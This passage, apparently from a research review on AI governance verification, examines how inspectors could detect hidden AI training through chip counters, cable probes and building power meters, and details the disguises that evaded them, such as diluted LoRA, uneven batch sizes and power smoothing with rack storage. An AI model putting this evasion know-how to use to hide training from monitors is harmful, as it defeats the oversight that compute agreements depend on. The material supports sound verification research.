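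Simpler methods fail because some inference loads a chip in the same way as training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and calculated each one's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them (35 per cent), it fell within the range for training, and some prefill matched training almost exactly. The classifier therefore relies on patterns over time. The version meant for real use first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. The second step ignores absolute levels, so an operator can't disguise training just by lowering the power to a typical inference level.

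The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. At that rate, a chip that never trains would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to judge hours of readings together.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2 per cent as a baseline for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. The classifier had also already seen examples of those disguises. In a cleaner test, on ordinary workloads they had not used to fit the classifier, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent.

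The method also worked on unfamiliar NVIDIA hardware. A classifier fitted on eight of the chip models was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth, at least for undisguised work. But a classifier fitted on a single consumer chip was often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-center chips. The experiment included no Huawei chips, which an inspector in China might well encounter.

### Five rounds between monitor and evader

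In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and then refitted the classifier with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. They also tested each family on a classifier trained on other disguises but not that one, which is the closest match to an operator who invents a new disguise.

| Round | Family of disguise | Detected by a classifier fitted only on ordinary work | Detected by a classifier fitted on other disguises |
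|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the round-4 classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

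After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. The operator's advantage therefore comes from using new disguises, and an inspector gains a lot by collecting examples of as many disguises as possible beforehand.

On average, the classifier detected unseen disguises 95.2 per cent of the time across the 18 families designed without inside knowledge, and 92.2 per cent across all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give the average for all 20 as 98.2 per cent, which is the overall accuracy.) These averages count every family equally, but an operator would choose the one that works best. The most effective disguise designed without inside knowledge was keeping the chip's utilisation low, which the classifier detected 59 per cent of the time. The most effective one designed with inside knowledge was diluted LoRA, in which the chip trains a small set of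 added weights between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the operator had the same knowledge but trained the whole model.

The detection rate might fall even lower than 43 per cent. The operator had seen the round-4 classifier, but the 43 per cent comes from the next classifier, which was fitted on other round-5 disguises. Rahman and Tajdari did not let the operator study this newer classifier and try again, and they leave open whether an operator with this kind of access could always win.

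A post on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, also treats such access as the normal case between rival states. It suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of the measurements secret. That would help against an operator who trains only when nobody is measuring, but not against a disguise that works all the time.

Flagging 43 per cent of windows would also be enough for the inspector to recognise hidden training within an hour, provided the missed windows are spread evenly. Of the 120 windows of 30 seconds in an hour, the classifier would flag about 51 during hidden training and about 4 at an honest site. But the 43 per cent is an average over three variants of the disguise. If the classifier nearly always missed one variant, watching that variant for longer would achieve little.

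Some disguises also left traces outside the AI chip. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug comparison, the rest of the desktop machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, because those disguises kept the main processor busy. A meter on the server can detect this extra power draw, which the chip's counters don't measure.

### Training spread over several chips

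Large training runs use many chips, so the multi-chip results matter most for an agreement. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises on servers with up to eight chips. Some diluted the training on every chip or staggered it between chips. The classifier detected 99.6 to 100 per cent of this training without having seen the disguise before.

The paper attributes the result to the traffic between chips, which an operator also has to disguise. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA chips in a server, so the classifier can only have picked up this traffic indirectly, for example through its effect on power. All four disguises also date from round 4, before the operator could study the classifier. Nobody has yet tested detection across several chips against an operator who knows the detector, which is what an inspector would expect to face with a state.

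### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200 running 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They used each model for inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights of a finished model; LoRA; and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches of data before each optimiser update. They made ten recordings of each combination of model and workload and 250 of non-AI work, for a total of 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each.

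A random forest fitted to 30 features correctly sorted 97 per cent of recordings into training, inference and non-AI work when tested on language models left out of the fitting, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". Most of the features describe how the variation in the current is distributed across frequencies, and none depends on the size of the current.

A slower probe may be enough for the inspector. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about ten million to 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only to about 95 per cent. At two bytes per sample, 100,000 probes would produce 2 terabytes of data a second at the full rate, but less than 8 gigabytes at the lower rate.

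Next, they tried four disguises on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings. On four of the models, they also measured how much each disguise slowed training. The last column of the table converts these slowdowns into the chip-hours needed to train on the same number of tokens.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier fitted only on ordinary work | Detected by a classifier fitted on the other three disguises | Chip-hours compared with undisguised full fine-tuning |
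|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 1.4–2.3 times |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 1.9–2.3 times |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 1.5–3.3 times |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 1.5–3.3 times |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average across the 17 models. For diluted LoRA, the interval is 48 to 88 per cent. That is almost three times as wide as it would be if every model had the same 68 per cent chance of detection in each recording, which would give roughly 61 to 75 per cent. The extra width suggests that the classifier caught diluted LoRA nearly every time on some models and hardly ever on others. An operator could find out in advance on which models diluted LoRA usually goes undetected.

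### The mark of the optimiser update

In diluted LoRA, the quiet optimiser update takes up only about 1 per cent of a recording (50 milliseconds out of five seconds), so it hardly changes features calculated over the whole recording.

Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for this one moment. It measures how strongly the current fluctuates, finds the quietest 20 milliseconds and calculates

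depth = 1 − (fluctuation in the quietest 20 milliseconds) / (median fluctuation)

The forward and backward passes are fairly steady, so their dip depth is close to 0. For diluted LoRA, the depth was typically about 0.68. An idle chip is quiet too, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10 kilohertz, which is true of optimiser updates but not of idling. If a recording labelled as inference contains a deep enough dip of this kind, the rule relabels it as training.

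The rule raised detection of diluted LoRA to between 98 and 100 per cent for the classifier fitted on the other disguises. This result is weaker than it looks because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with diluted LoRA in mind. They did not test an operator who knew about the rule and tried to conceal the dip.

The rule also adds false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that it would wrongly relabel none of the ordinary recordings. But when they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the classifier fitted on ordinary work and 2.5 points for the one fitted on disguises. A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so a rise of 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra false alarms a day from one chip.

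A later check suggests that neither classifier would transfer easily to other work. Kimpson refitted both on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to new recordings from an H200 running a much smaller model. The classifier fitted on disguises labelled all of the permitted prefill as training. The classifier fitted only on ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the prefill, but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. The comparison isn't exact, because Kimpson's measuring set-up differed somewhat and the refitted classifier for ordinary work reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. Still, an inspector could not have known beforehand which of the two errors to expect.

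### What the disguises would cost a state

Gargiulo and Kulp report that disguising training cuts throughput by 28.1 to 69.3 per cent. If a disguise cuts training speed by a share *p*, the operator needs 1 / (1 − *p*) times as many chip-hours, which is about 1.4 times as many at the smallest loss and 3.3 times at the largest. A 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days on the same chips. To finish on time, the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips.

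*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes research on training runs spread over sites too small for regulators to track. The research found that less than $4 billion of hardware is enough to exceed 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in current regulation. With the largest slowdown and the same deadline, the hardware would cost about $13 billion. A government with the kind of budget Scher and Thiergart assume could probably afford this if it badly wanted the model. The LessWrong post likewise says of operators who don't need a profit that "they can pay and they can wait".

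The extra chip-hours don't fully measure what the operator loses, because they are based on how many tokens are processed, not how much the model learns from them. The disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, which only adapts an existing model and can't replace the long initial training that creates a new frontier model. This makes it less important for an agreement that only limits very large runs. It would matter more if the agreement also restricted further training of finished models, which Scher and Thiergart think may become necessary.

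The disguises tested did a poor job of hiding the kinds of training that could produce a new model. Dilution roughly doubled the chip-hours, which a state can afford, but a classifier that had not been trained on diluted runs still caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings.

### Does the backward pass give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also argue on theoretical grounds that training can't be hidden completely. Because of the backward pass, training needs about three times as much energy per token as inference. In their view, an operator can shift this energy or train less, but can't remove the difference without skipping the step that changes the weights.

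Let *e* be the energy that a forward pass uses for one token. The energy *E* is then

*E* = *e* · *n* for inference on *n* tokens

*E* = 3 · *e* · *m* for training on *m* tokens

The argument is correct for each token, but the inspector can measure only *E*, not *n* or *m*. A reading of 300*e* could come from inference on 300 tokens or from training on 100.

Measuring power instead of total energy doesn't solve the problem. A fully loaded chip can draw similar power in the forward and backward passes, and training processes fewer tokens per second than inference. Training often draws more power than decode, but prefill loads the chip much as training does.

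The numbers in the formula aren't fixed either. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator can change the energy per operation, for example by changing the number format. LoRA brings the factor of three closer to two, because about half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and the chip can skip this for weights that stay fixed. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier doesn't depend on the argument, since the version meant for real use doesn't use absolute power to separate training from inference.

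The argument would be useful if the inspector could count the tokens in some other way. Suppose a site uses enough energy for inference on 3 billion tokens a day, and the operator secretly diverts a tenth of it to training. That is enough to train on only 100 million tokens, but the site serves 300 million fewer tokens than its energy use implies. An inspector with a reliable count of the tokens served would notice the gap. If the inspector has no such count, the operator can claim to have served all 3 billion.

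The optimiser update is better evidence of training than the backward pass because it differs from the rest of the computation in kind, not just in amount. But its signal gets weaker as fewer weights change.

### From one chip to a large run

That shrinking could become a problem in large runs, where many chips share one copy of the model. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, a single chip updated every weight in a model with up to 21 billion weights. If 1,000 chips evenly shared a model with a trillion weights, each would update only 1 billion, and the dip might last about a twentieth as long. A rule that averages over 20 milliseconds could then miss it. But the chips in a large run also pause to exchange gradients, and Rahman and Tajdari's results on servers suggest that this makes training easier to recognise. Neither experiment used more than one server, so it's unclear which effect would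 be stronger.

A recording can also be too short to capture a training update. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a very large run, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each iteration takes 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could fall entirely between two updates. Longer recordings would fix this, but nobody has measured their detection and false-alarm rates.

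False-alarm rates at a working data center are also unknown. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a system serving many users at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill. Prefill is harder to classify than decode because it resembles training, and Kimpson's refitted classifiers never mistook decode for training. But a real site mixes prefill and decode in constantly changing proportions.

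Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. They did not test an operator who also rewrites the low-level programs that control the chip's individual calculations, which a state could afford to do. Gargiulo and Kulp used only four disguises and describe their results as initial insights, not a full test against a hostile operator.

Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow measurements at individual chips. Asking to probe only some of the chips could be more acceptable. If a hidden run used a tenth of a site's chips and the inspector probed 50 chosen at random, the chance that none of them belonged to the run would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But a probe clamped to a cable is easy to see, so the operator could keep the run off chips that have one. To prevent this, the inspector would have to move the probes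 without warning, or install one on every chip and not reveal which were recording.

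## Training rhythm at the building's power meter

A state is more likely to accept a meter on the building's main supply than a probe on every supply cable. This meter can't show the brief optimiser update, but it can track the slower rhythm of power use across the whole run.

### Why the whole building swings

One chip's pauses are too small to see in a building's total load, so the rhythm is visible only because the chips pause together. If 10,000 chips each drop by 300 watts at the same moment, the total drops by 3 megawatts. If the chips fluctuated independently by the same amount, most of the fluctuations would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 30 kilowatts, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of chips.

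The pauses come when the chips exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an NVIDIA H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly when it stops to communicate. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured the effect in a large production run. They found that the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, and they expect swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts in the biggest jobs.

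Such a rhythm can be visible even outside the building. Engineers at the American utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings at a substation that served a data center. Because they noticed the swings after a nearby line failed, the cause looked like a fault in the grid. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, used a long record to trace the swings to cycling in the data center's own load. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that the load cycled about 0.40 times per second and that the record covered a year.

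The rhythm varies over a run. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated processor or congested network link slows the entire run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which such faults slowed training by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 or 2 per cent. An inspector who looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency will often miss the run, because these changes in speed spread its signal over several frequencies during the recording.

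### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their solution from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. Their detector, a Viterbi tracker, works in three steps.

The tracker begins with a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, spaced one-sixteenth of a cycle per second apart.

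The tracker then turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. For each frame, it compares every frequency with the median of that frame:

contrast = ln(power at this frequency / median power in this frame)

A frequency with typical power has a contrast of 0, and one with 20 times the typical power has a contrast of about 3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the building's load doesn't look like a rhythm.

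Finally, the tracker looks for a path across the map that picks one frequency in each frame, stays on high contrast and doesn't jump around. The score of the best path is

*V* = (1/*N*) · max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − *λ* · Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the path's position in frame *j*, counted in frequency steps, and *L* is the contrast at that point. The second sum counts the steps the path moves up or down between frames. Each step carries a penalty of *λ*, which the study sets to 1.

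Suppose a training rhythm with a contrast of 3 moves up by one step. A path that follows it gains 3 points and loses 1 for the move, while a path that stays put gains about 0, so the best path follows the rhythm. Inference produces isolated high points on the map. If the next one has a contrast of 2 but lies four steps away, the penalty for moving there is larger than the 2 points gained. The best path through inference therefore has a low score, even if inference makes the building's power fluctuate more than training does.

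The tracker doesn't have to try all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths. At each frame, it keeps only the best path ending at each of the 23 frequencies and extends those paths to the next frame. It raises an alarm if the final score exceeds a threshold, which the study set so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows of permitted work would cause a false alarm. In one example, a recording of inference scored 0.73, below a threshold of about 0.91.

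In simulated recordings where the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected every run when the rhythm's typical drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less, and 96 per cent of runs when it was 1.5. A standard test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the typical drift was 0.1 cycles per second and 23 per cent when it was 0.4.

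The limits of the tracker's frequency range could matter more than the drift. The simulated runs had 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second, a range taken from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). But Choukse and colleagues report that the power drops can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the scale of the job. NASPI (2026), a North American group that works on grid measurement, puts the usual range at 0.1 to 1 cycle per second. The Llama-sized run in Scher and Thiergart's example takes 6.2 seconds per iteration, or 0.16 cycles per second, which is about half the lowest frequency the tracker searches.

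Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. They also argue that if an operator deliberately slowed the rhythm, the model would have to process more data between updates and would learn less from it. That argument doesn't apply to a run whose rhythm is already slow because of its size. A slow cycle with sharp edges also produces overtones at multiples of its frequency. Some would fall inside the search band, but they didn't test whether the tracker would find them. Very large runs are the ones an agreement would limit, so the wider search needs testing before anyone relies on the published rates.

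### How fast the meter has to be

The inspector chooses the meter, and the requirements are modest. In the simulations, the tracker needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The limit on averaging follows from a short formula. If a rhythm has *f* cycles per second and each reading is an average over *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that survives is

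|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

For a rhythm of one cycle per second and an average over one second, the fraction of the swing that survives is sin(π)/π, which is zero. A one-second window always contains exactly one full cycle, no matter when it starts, so every reading is the same. Averaging over half a second leaves 64 per cent of the swing, and averaging over a tenth of a second leaves 98 per cent. In the simulations, the detection rate was 94 per cent with half-second averages and 32 per cent with one-second averages. Some runs were still detected with one-second averages because their rhythm was faster or slower than one cycle per second.

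Reading the meter too rarely also makes the rhythm harder to detect. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading a second always catches a one-second cycle at the same point, so the load appears constant. Detection fell to 33 per cent at that rate. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter did not filter out fast signals. Without a filter, a rhythm too fast for the meter appears as a false slower one, which the tracker can still find. Many meters filter out fast signals to prevent this. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, so an inspector should ask for more than the minimum.

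The power readings that operators already collect are too slow to track the rhythm of training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes power supplies that average their readings over one second and log them every few seconds. An inspector who relied on this data would miss most of the signal even if the operator were honest.

Suitable instruments are common on power grids. Utilities watch for instability with phasor measurement units, which according to NASPI are already widely used to monitor oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 cycles per second. Cheerla describes units that report 30 or 60 times a second. An inspector would have to install its own, because the state controls the utility and could falsify the utility's readings.

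### Eight ways to blur the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then tried their eight disguises against the tracker at different strengths. They ran four of them on an NVIDIA A100 chip to measure how much each one slowed training. The table shows the strongest result for each disguise, plus a second version of the most successful one.

| Family | Disguise | Most five-minute windows hidden | Measured cost |
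|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Random pauses between iterations | 24% | 159% more time |
| Timing | A pace that wanders | 3% | 356% more time at a strong setting |
| Timing | Shifted boundaries between iterations | 0% | Not measured |
| Timing | Uneven work per iteration | 55% | No more time per token, but 267% more computing for the same result |
| Timing | Uneven work, with the average unchanged | 73% | 93% more computing for the same result |
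| Frequency | A faster or slower rhythm within the search band | 0% | Not measured |
| Waveform | Softer jumps in power | 0% | Not measured |
| Waveform | More power during the pauses | 0% | Measured only together with random pauses |
| Mixing | Dilution with other work | 0% | Not measured |

Every disguise except uneven work gains the operator very little. The tracker caught at least 95 per cent of windows in 43 of the 46 combinations of disguise and strength. Random pauses left the operator's chips idle for more than half the time, and the inspector still saw three windows out of four. Longer pauses were worse, hiding 12 per cent of windows while adding 375 per cent to the training time.

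How well uneven work hides the training rhythm depends heavily on the detector. It hid 88 per cent of windows from tests for a fixed frequency without slowing the chips. The operator had to make the work much more uneven to evade the tracker, and every weaker setting of the first version hid 5 per cent of windows or less.

The zero for dilution is less reassuring than it looks, because the tracker may have picked up other jobs in place of the main run. When the main run's share of the load shrank in the simulation, smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms took up the rest. In a separate test, three other classifiers caught every run that made up half the load alongside unrelated work. Neither test covers a small training run in a building otherwise running inference, which is the more natural way to hide one.

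The tracker scores only the single best path. A detector that added up the evidence from all paths would catch some of the windows that uneven work hides. When Kimpson and colleagues did this, detection rose from 45 to 61 per cent for the first version of uneven work and from 28 to 36 per cent for the second, so most of the windows the tracker had missed still went undetected.

### Why uneven work slows learning

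Uneven work costs no chip time, because the chips never stand idle. The operator pays by learning less from the same data.

In training, the chips process data in small portions and add up the gradients of several portions before each update. The data that goes into one update is called a batch. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy guess at the best direction for the weights. A bigger batch averages out the noise, but once the direction is fairly accurate, more data adds little. A standard model of this effect gives the progress from one update, as a share of the most that a single update could achieve:

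progress = *B* / (*B* + *B*ₙ)

*B* is the batch size, and *B*ₙ, the noise scale, is the batch size at which an update achieves half the maximum. Kimpson and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 14 portions in a test where ordinary batches had 8 portions.

Two ordinary updates of 8 portions each make 8/22 + 8/22 = 0.73 units of progress. If the operator splits the same 16 portions into batches of 2 and 14, it gets 2/16 + 14/28 = 0.63 units, or 14 per cent less. This is because most of the portions are in the large batch, where each one adds less progress. To escape the tracker, the operator has to make the batches differ far more than this, so it loses much more progress.

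To measure the extra computing, the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule. The first version of uneven work needed 267 per cent more computing to reach the same loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction error. It also made the average batch about three times as large, so the model received only a third as many updates. The second version kept the average batch the same and needed 93 per cent more computing. An informed operator would choose the second version because it hides more and needs less computing. Adjusting the learning rate and other training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra computing only to 81 per cent.

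It is unknown whether the 93 per cent figure holds for a frontier model. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted an overhead of 163 per cent for the first version and the measured overhead was 267 per cent. It implies that the disguise adds less overhead when an operator's usual batch is small relative to the noise scale. The predicted overhead is 184 per cent with a noise scale of 8 portions and 53 per cent with a noise scale of 128.

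### Watching for a whole day

An inspector can look at a full day of five-minute windows before deciding. If the second version of uneven work hid 73 per cent of windows at random, the tracker would still flag almost 80 of the day's 288 windows, compared with about 3 at an honest site, so the inspector would notice any run within a day.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings of 24 hours. They compared each window with 5,000 windows of permitted work and calculated *p*, roughly the share of the permitted windows that scored at least as high. They then converted it into a factor:

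*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A window in the middle of the permitted range (*p* = 0.5) has a factor of 0.7, and a window in the top 1 per cent has a factor of 5. The test multiplies the factors as windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the first two windows both scored higher than all 5,000 permitted ones, they would trigger the alarm, since each would have a factor of about 35. At an honest site, the factors average 1 across possible scores. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

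Within six hours, the test flagged every run with the first version of uneven work and 75 per cent of runs with the second. It flagged 87 per cent of runs with the second version within a day and missed the other 13 per cent.

The test misses these runs because a run keeps roughly the same rhythm all day, so its windows resemble each other, and at some rhythms uneven work hides nearly all of them. In 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker flagged 2 per cent of windows or fewer, hardly more than at an honest site. For 25 runs, the product of the factors didn't grow on average, so the test would never have flagged them. An operator could rehearse to find rhythms that the test misses.

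### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Making the work uneven wastes some of the operator's computing capacity. An operator can avoid this loss by leaving the training unchanged and removing its rhythm from the building's power supply. Grid companies increasingly require something similar.

Power swings of this size can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues explain that the swings can match the natural frequencies of long transmission lines and of the shafts that connect turbines to generators, and then build up with each cycle. *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026) presents the frequency bands that concern Southern Company, an American utility. Cheerla reports that the utility caps swings of 0.1 to 5 cycles per second at 10 megawatts. That range covers the tracker's entire search band.

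A rough comparison with the building-meter simulations suggests that obeying such a cap would hide the largest runs best and fail to hide some smaller ones, because the cap is fixed in megawatts. A 100-megawatt run whose power drops by 30 per cent swings by 30 megawatts, so it would have to lose roughly two-thirds of its swing. A one-gigawatt run with the same percentage drop would have to lose about 97 per cent. In the simulations, suppressing half of the swing around the training frequency reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points, while suppressing 90 per cent or more near the middle of the search band reduced it to between 45 and 63 per cent.

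Operators can smooth the load in several ways, and none of the measured costs comes near the 93 per cent for uneven work.

| Method | What it achieves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives chips filler work during pauses | Removed the visible training pulses from a region-scale cluster | Less than 3% of performance |
| A minimum power level set in the chip | Keeps the chip at up to 90% of its rated power | 10.5% more energy in a simulation |
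| Capacitors in the rack's power supply | Largely removed the variations in a test rack | Built into new racks |
| Separate storage unit on the rack | Limits how fast the grid-side load can change | $3,500 in parts for up to 10 kilowatts |

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports the result for filler software, which seems to contradict the simulations, where drawing more power during the pauses never hid a run. One possible explanation is that the tracker may still detect pulses that people can no longer see on a graph. Another is that the simulated building also contained small training jobs, whose rhythms could stand out more clearly once the main run's power draw was flat. Running the tracker on recordings from a real cluster with the software switched on would show whether the software hides a run from it.

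The minimum power level on NVIDIA's GB200 chips can't flatten the load completely, as Choukse and colleagues point out. It can be set no higher than 90 per cent of rated power, and brief peaks reach 110 per cent, so the load can still vary by at least 20 per cent of rated power. Both this feature and the filler software waste energy, which an inspector might notice in a site's total consumption.

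Storage wastes much less. If a chip's power drops by Δ*P* during the pauses, an iteration lasts *T* seconds and the chip computes for a share *ρ* of that time, the energy needed to flatten one cycle is

*E* = Δ*P* · *ρ* · (1 − *ρ*) · *T*

Flattening a drop of 300 watts takes 68 joules of storage per chip if each iteration lasts one second and 65 per cent of that time is spent computing. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store 65 joules per chip. In a test rack training a language model, power supplies with built-in storage reduced peak demand by 30 per cent. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA gives 400 joules per chip. If all of that energy is usable, it would flatten the same drop over iterations of almost six seconds, or a drop of 800 watts over iterations of about two seconds.

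An operator with the newest racks has already paid for most of the storage as part of their price. Older sites could add it cheaply. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built the storage unit in the last row of the table. It works with any training software. At $3,500 for 10 kilowatts, the parts to buffer 100 megawatts would cost $35 million, while the chips cost billions. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* spreads changes that take milliseconds over thirty seconds or more, much longer than a typical iteration.

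Two other ways to hide the training rhythm are less useful. The backup batteries found in most data centers hold only a few minutes of energy, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that they aren't meant for constant smoothing. The paper also calls controlling larger battery systems for this purpose an open challenge. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes starting jobs a few seconds apart so that their power swings partly cancel, which requires no storage. This works for many separate jobs but not within a single large run, because its chips have to stay in step.

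The spread of smoothing makes the meter less useful, and the detection rates don't reflect this. A building without a visible rhythm may be doing inference, or it may be training with a bank of capacitors that smooths its power draw.

### A meter on the other side of the store

The second meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose, on the store or between it and the chips, works because the building's supply and the store together provide what the chips use at every moment:

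power from supply + power from store = power used by chips

When the supply is constant, the store's output must rise and fall exactly with the chips' demand, so a meter in either position would show the full training rhythm.

The capacitors in NVIDIA's new racks are inside the power supplies, so for these racks the meter would have to go inside too. All the chips in a synchronised run share one rhythm, so meters in a random sample of racks might be enough, as with probes on a random sample of chips.

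A second meter helps less when the smoothing happens inside the chip. Filler work or a minimum power level makes the chip itself draw steadier power, and there is no energy store for the inspector to measure. An inspector who can reach the racks might do better with the faster probes, but nobody has reported testing them on chips with smoothing switched on.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a schedule of work, and other work can follow the same schedule. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

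- a program that goes through all the steps of training and then discards the update
- a program that computes gradients without using them
- a repetitive program that has nothing to do with AI
- a cycle caused by power-control hardware
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Three classifiers, set to mislabel 1 per cent of ordinary inference as training, labelled each of these loads as training at least 97 per cent of the time.

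The researchers built these loads to resemble training, and the first was identical to training in the simulation, so the test isn't evidence that such loads are common. It does show a limit of the sensor, because no classifier can tell two loads apart from power readings that are the same. A faster meter wouldn't help with the first load either, since the program performs the update before discarding it. An operator trying to hide training has no reason to run that program.

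Innocent loads are the bigger worry. A group of servers that only processes prompts, or a large batch of test questions run overnight, may repeat the same steps in unison and produce a regular cycle. Measurements on an A100 also showed a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the chip's own power control. The controllers of different chips probably don't run in step, so this signal should weaken relative to the training signal as the number of chips grows.

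Gravitational-wave researchers also get false signals in their instruments, so they keep a list of frequencies to ignore. An inspector could make a similar list for each site, but would need enough access to study the site's hardware. An operator who knew the list could also match its training rhythm to one of the ignored frequencies.

An agreement might also permit some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a certain size. These jobs produce real training rhythms, and the tracker can't measure how large a run is. Permitted training made up only a tenth of the AI load at the simulated sites, so a site with more of it would need its own threshold.

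### Simulated power and synchronised training

Every detection rate for the building meter comes from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with real chips and an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. A single chip is a poor substitute because it never has to wait for others, so its power varies little with the training rhythm. On one A100, the change was only about 0.4 per cent.

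Some evidence supports the training half of the simulation. Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements of chips and data centers, though they had no data from the newest facilities. A participant in a discussion published by NASPI said that very few public power recordings come from real facilities. The production run that Choukse and colleagues measured and Dominion's substation record confirm that strong, slow power cycles exist outside simulations, but neither shows how often the tracker would detect them.

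The inference half is weaker because no recordings support it, and it determines the false-alarm rate. Ko and Zhu left inference out because they expected it to be small, irregular and mostly in separate buildings. An inspector would instead face a large site that has declared inference as its main work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector set the threshold from recordings of the site itself, made while it was certainly not training, but that reference could also be corrupted.

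The claim also covers only synchronised training. In asynchronous training, groups of chips don't wait for each other at every iteration, so the building's power draw may have no common rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested a mild form of this, a run whose rhythm wandered and slipped. Two of their three classifiers detected it in about half of the recordings, and the third detected it in all of them. A run with no shared rhythm would be harder to detect.

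Asynchronous methods have so far tended to produce less accurate models or learn more slowly, which has discouraged developers from using them. But Choukse and colleagues call on designers of AI systems to develop less synchronised training, because it would be easier on the grid. If that work succeeds, ordinary commercial training could lose the rhythm that an inspector looks for at the meter.

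## Total energy, numerical precision and the amount of hidden computing

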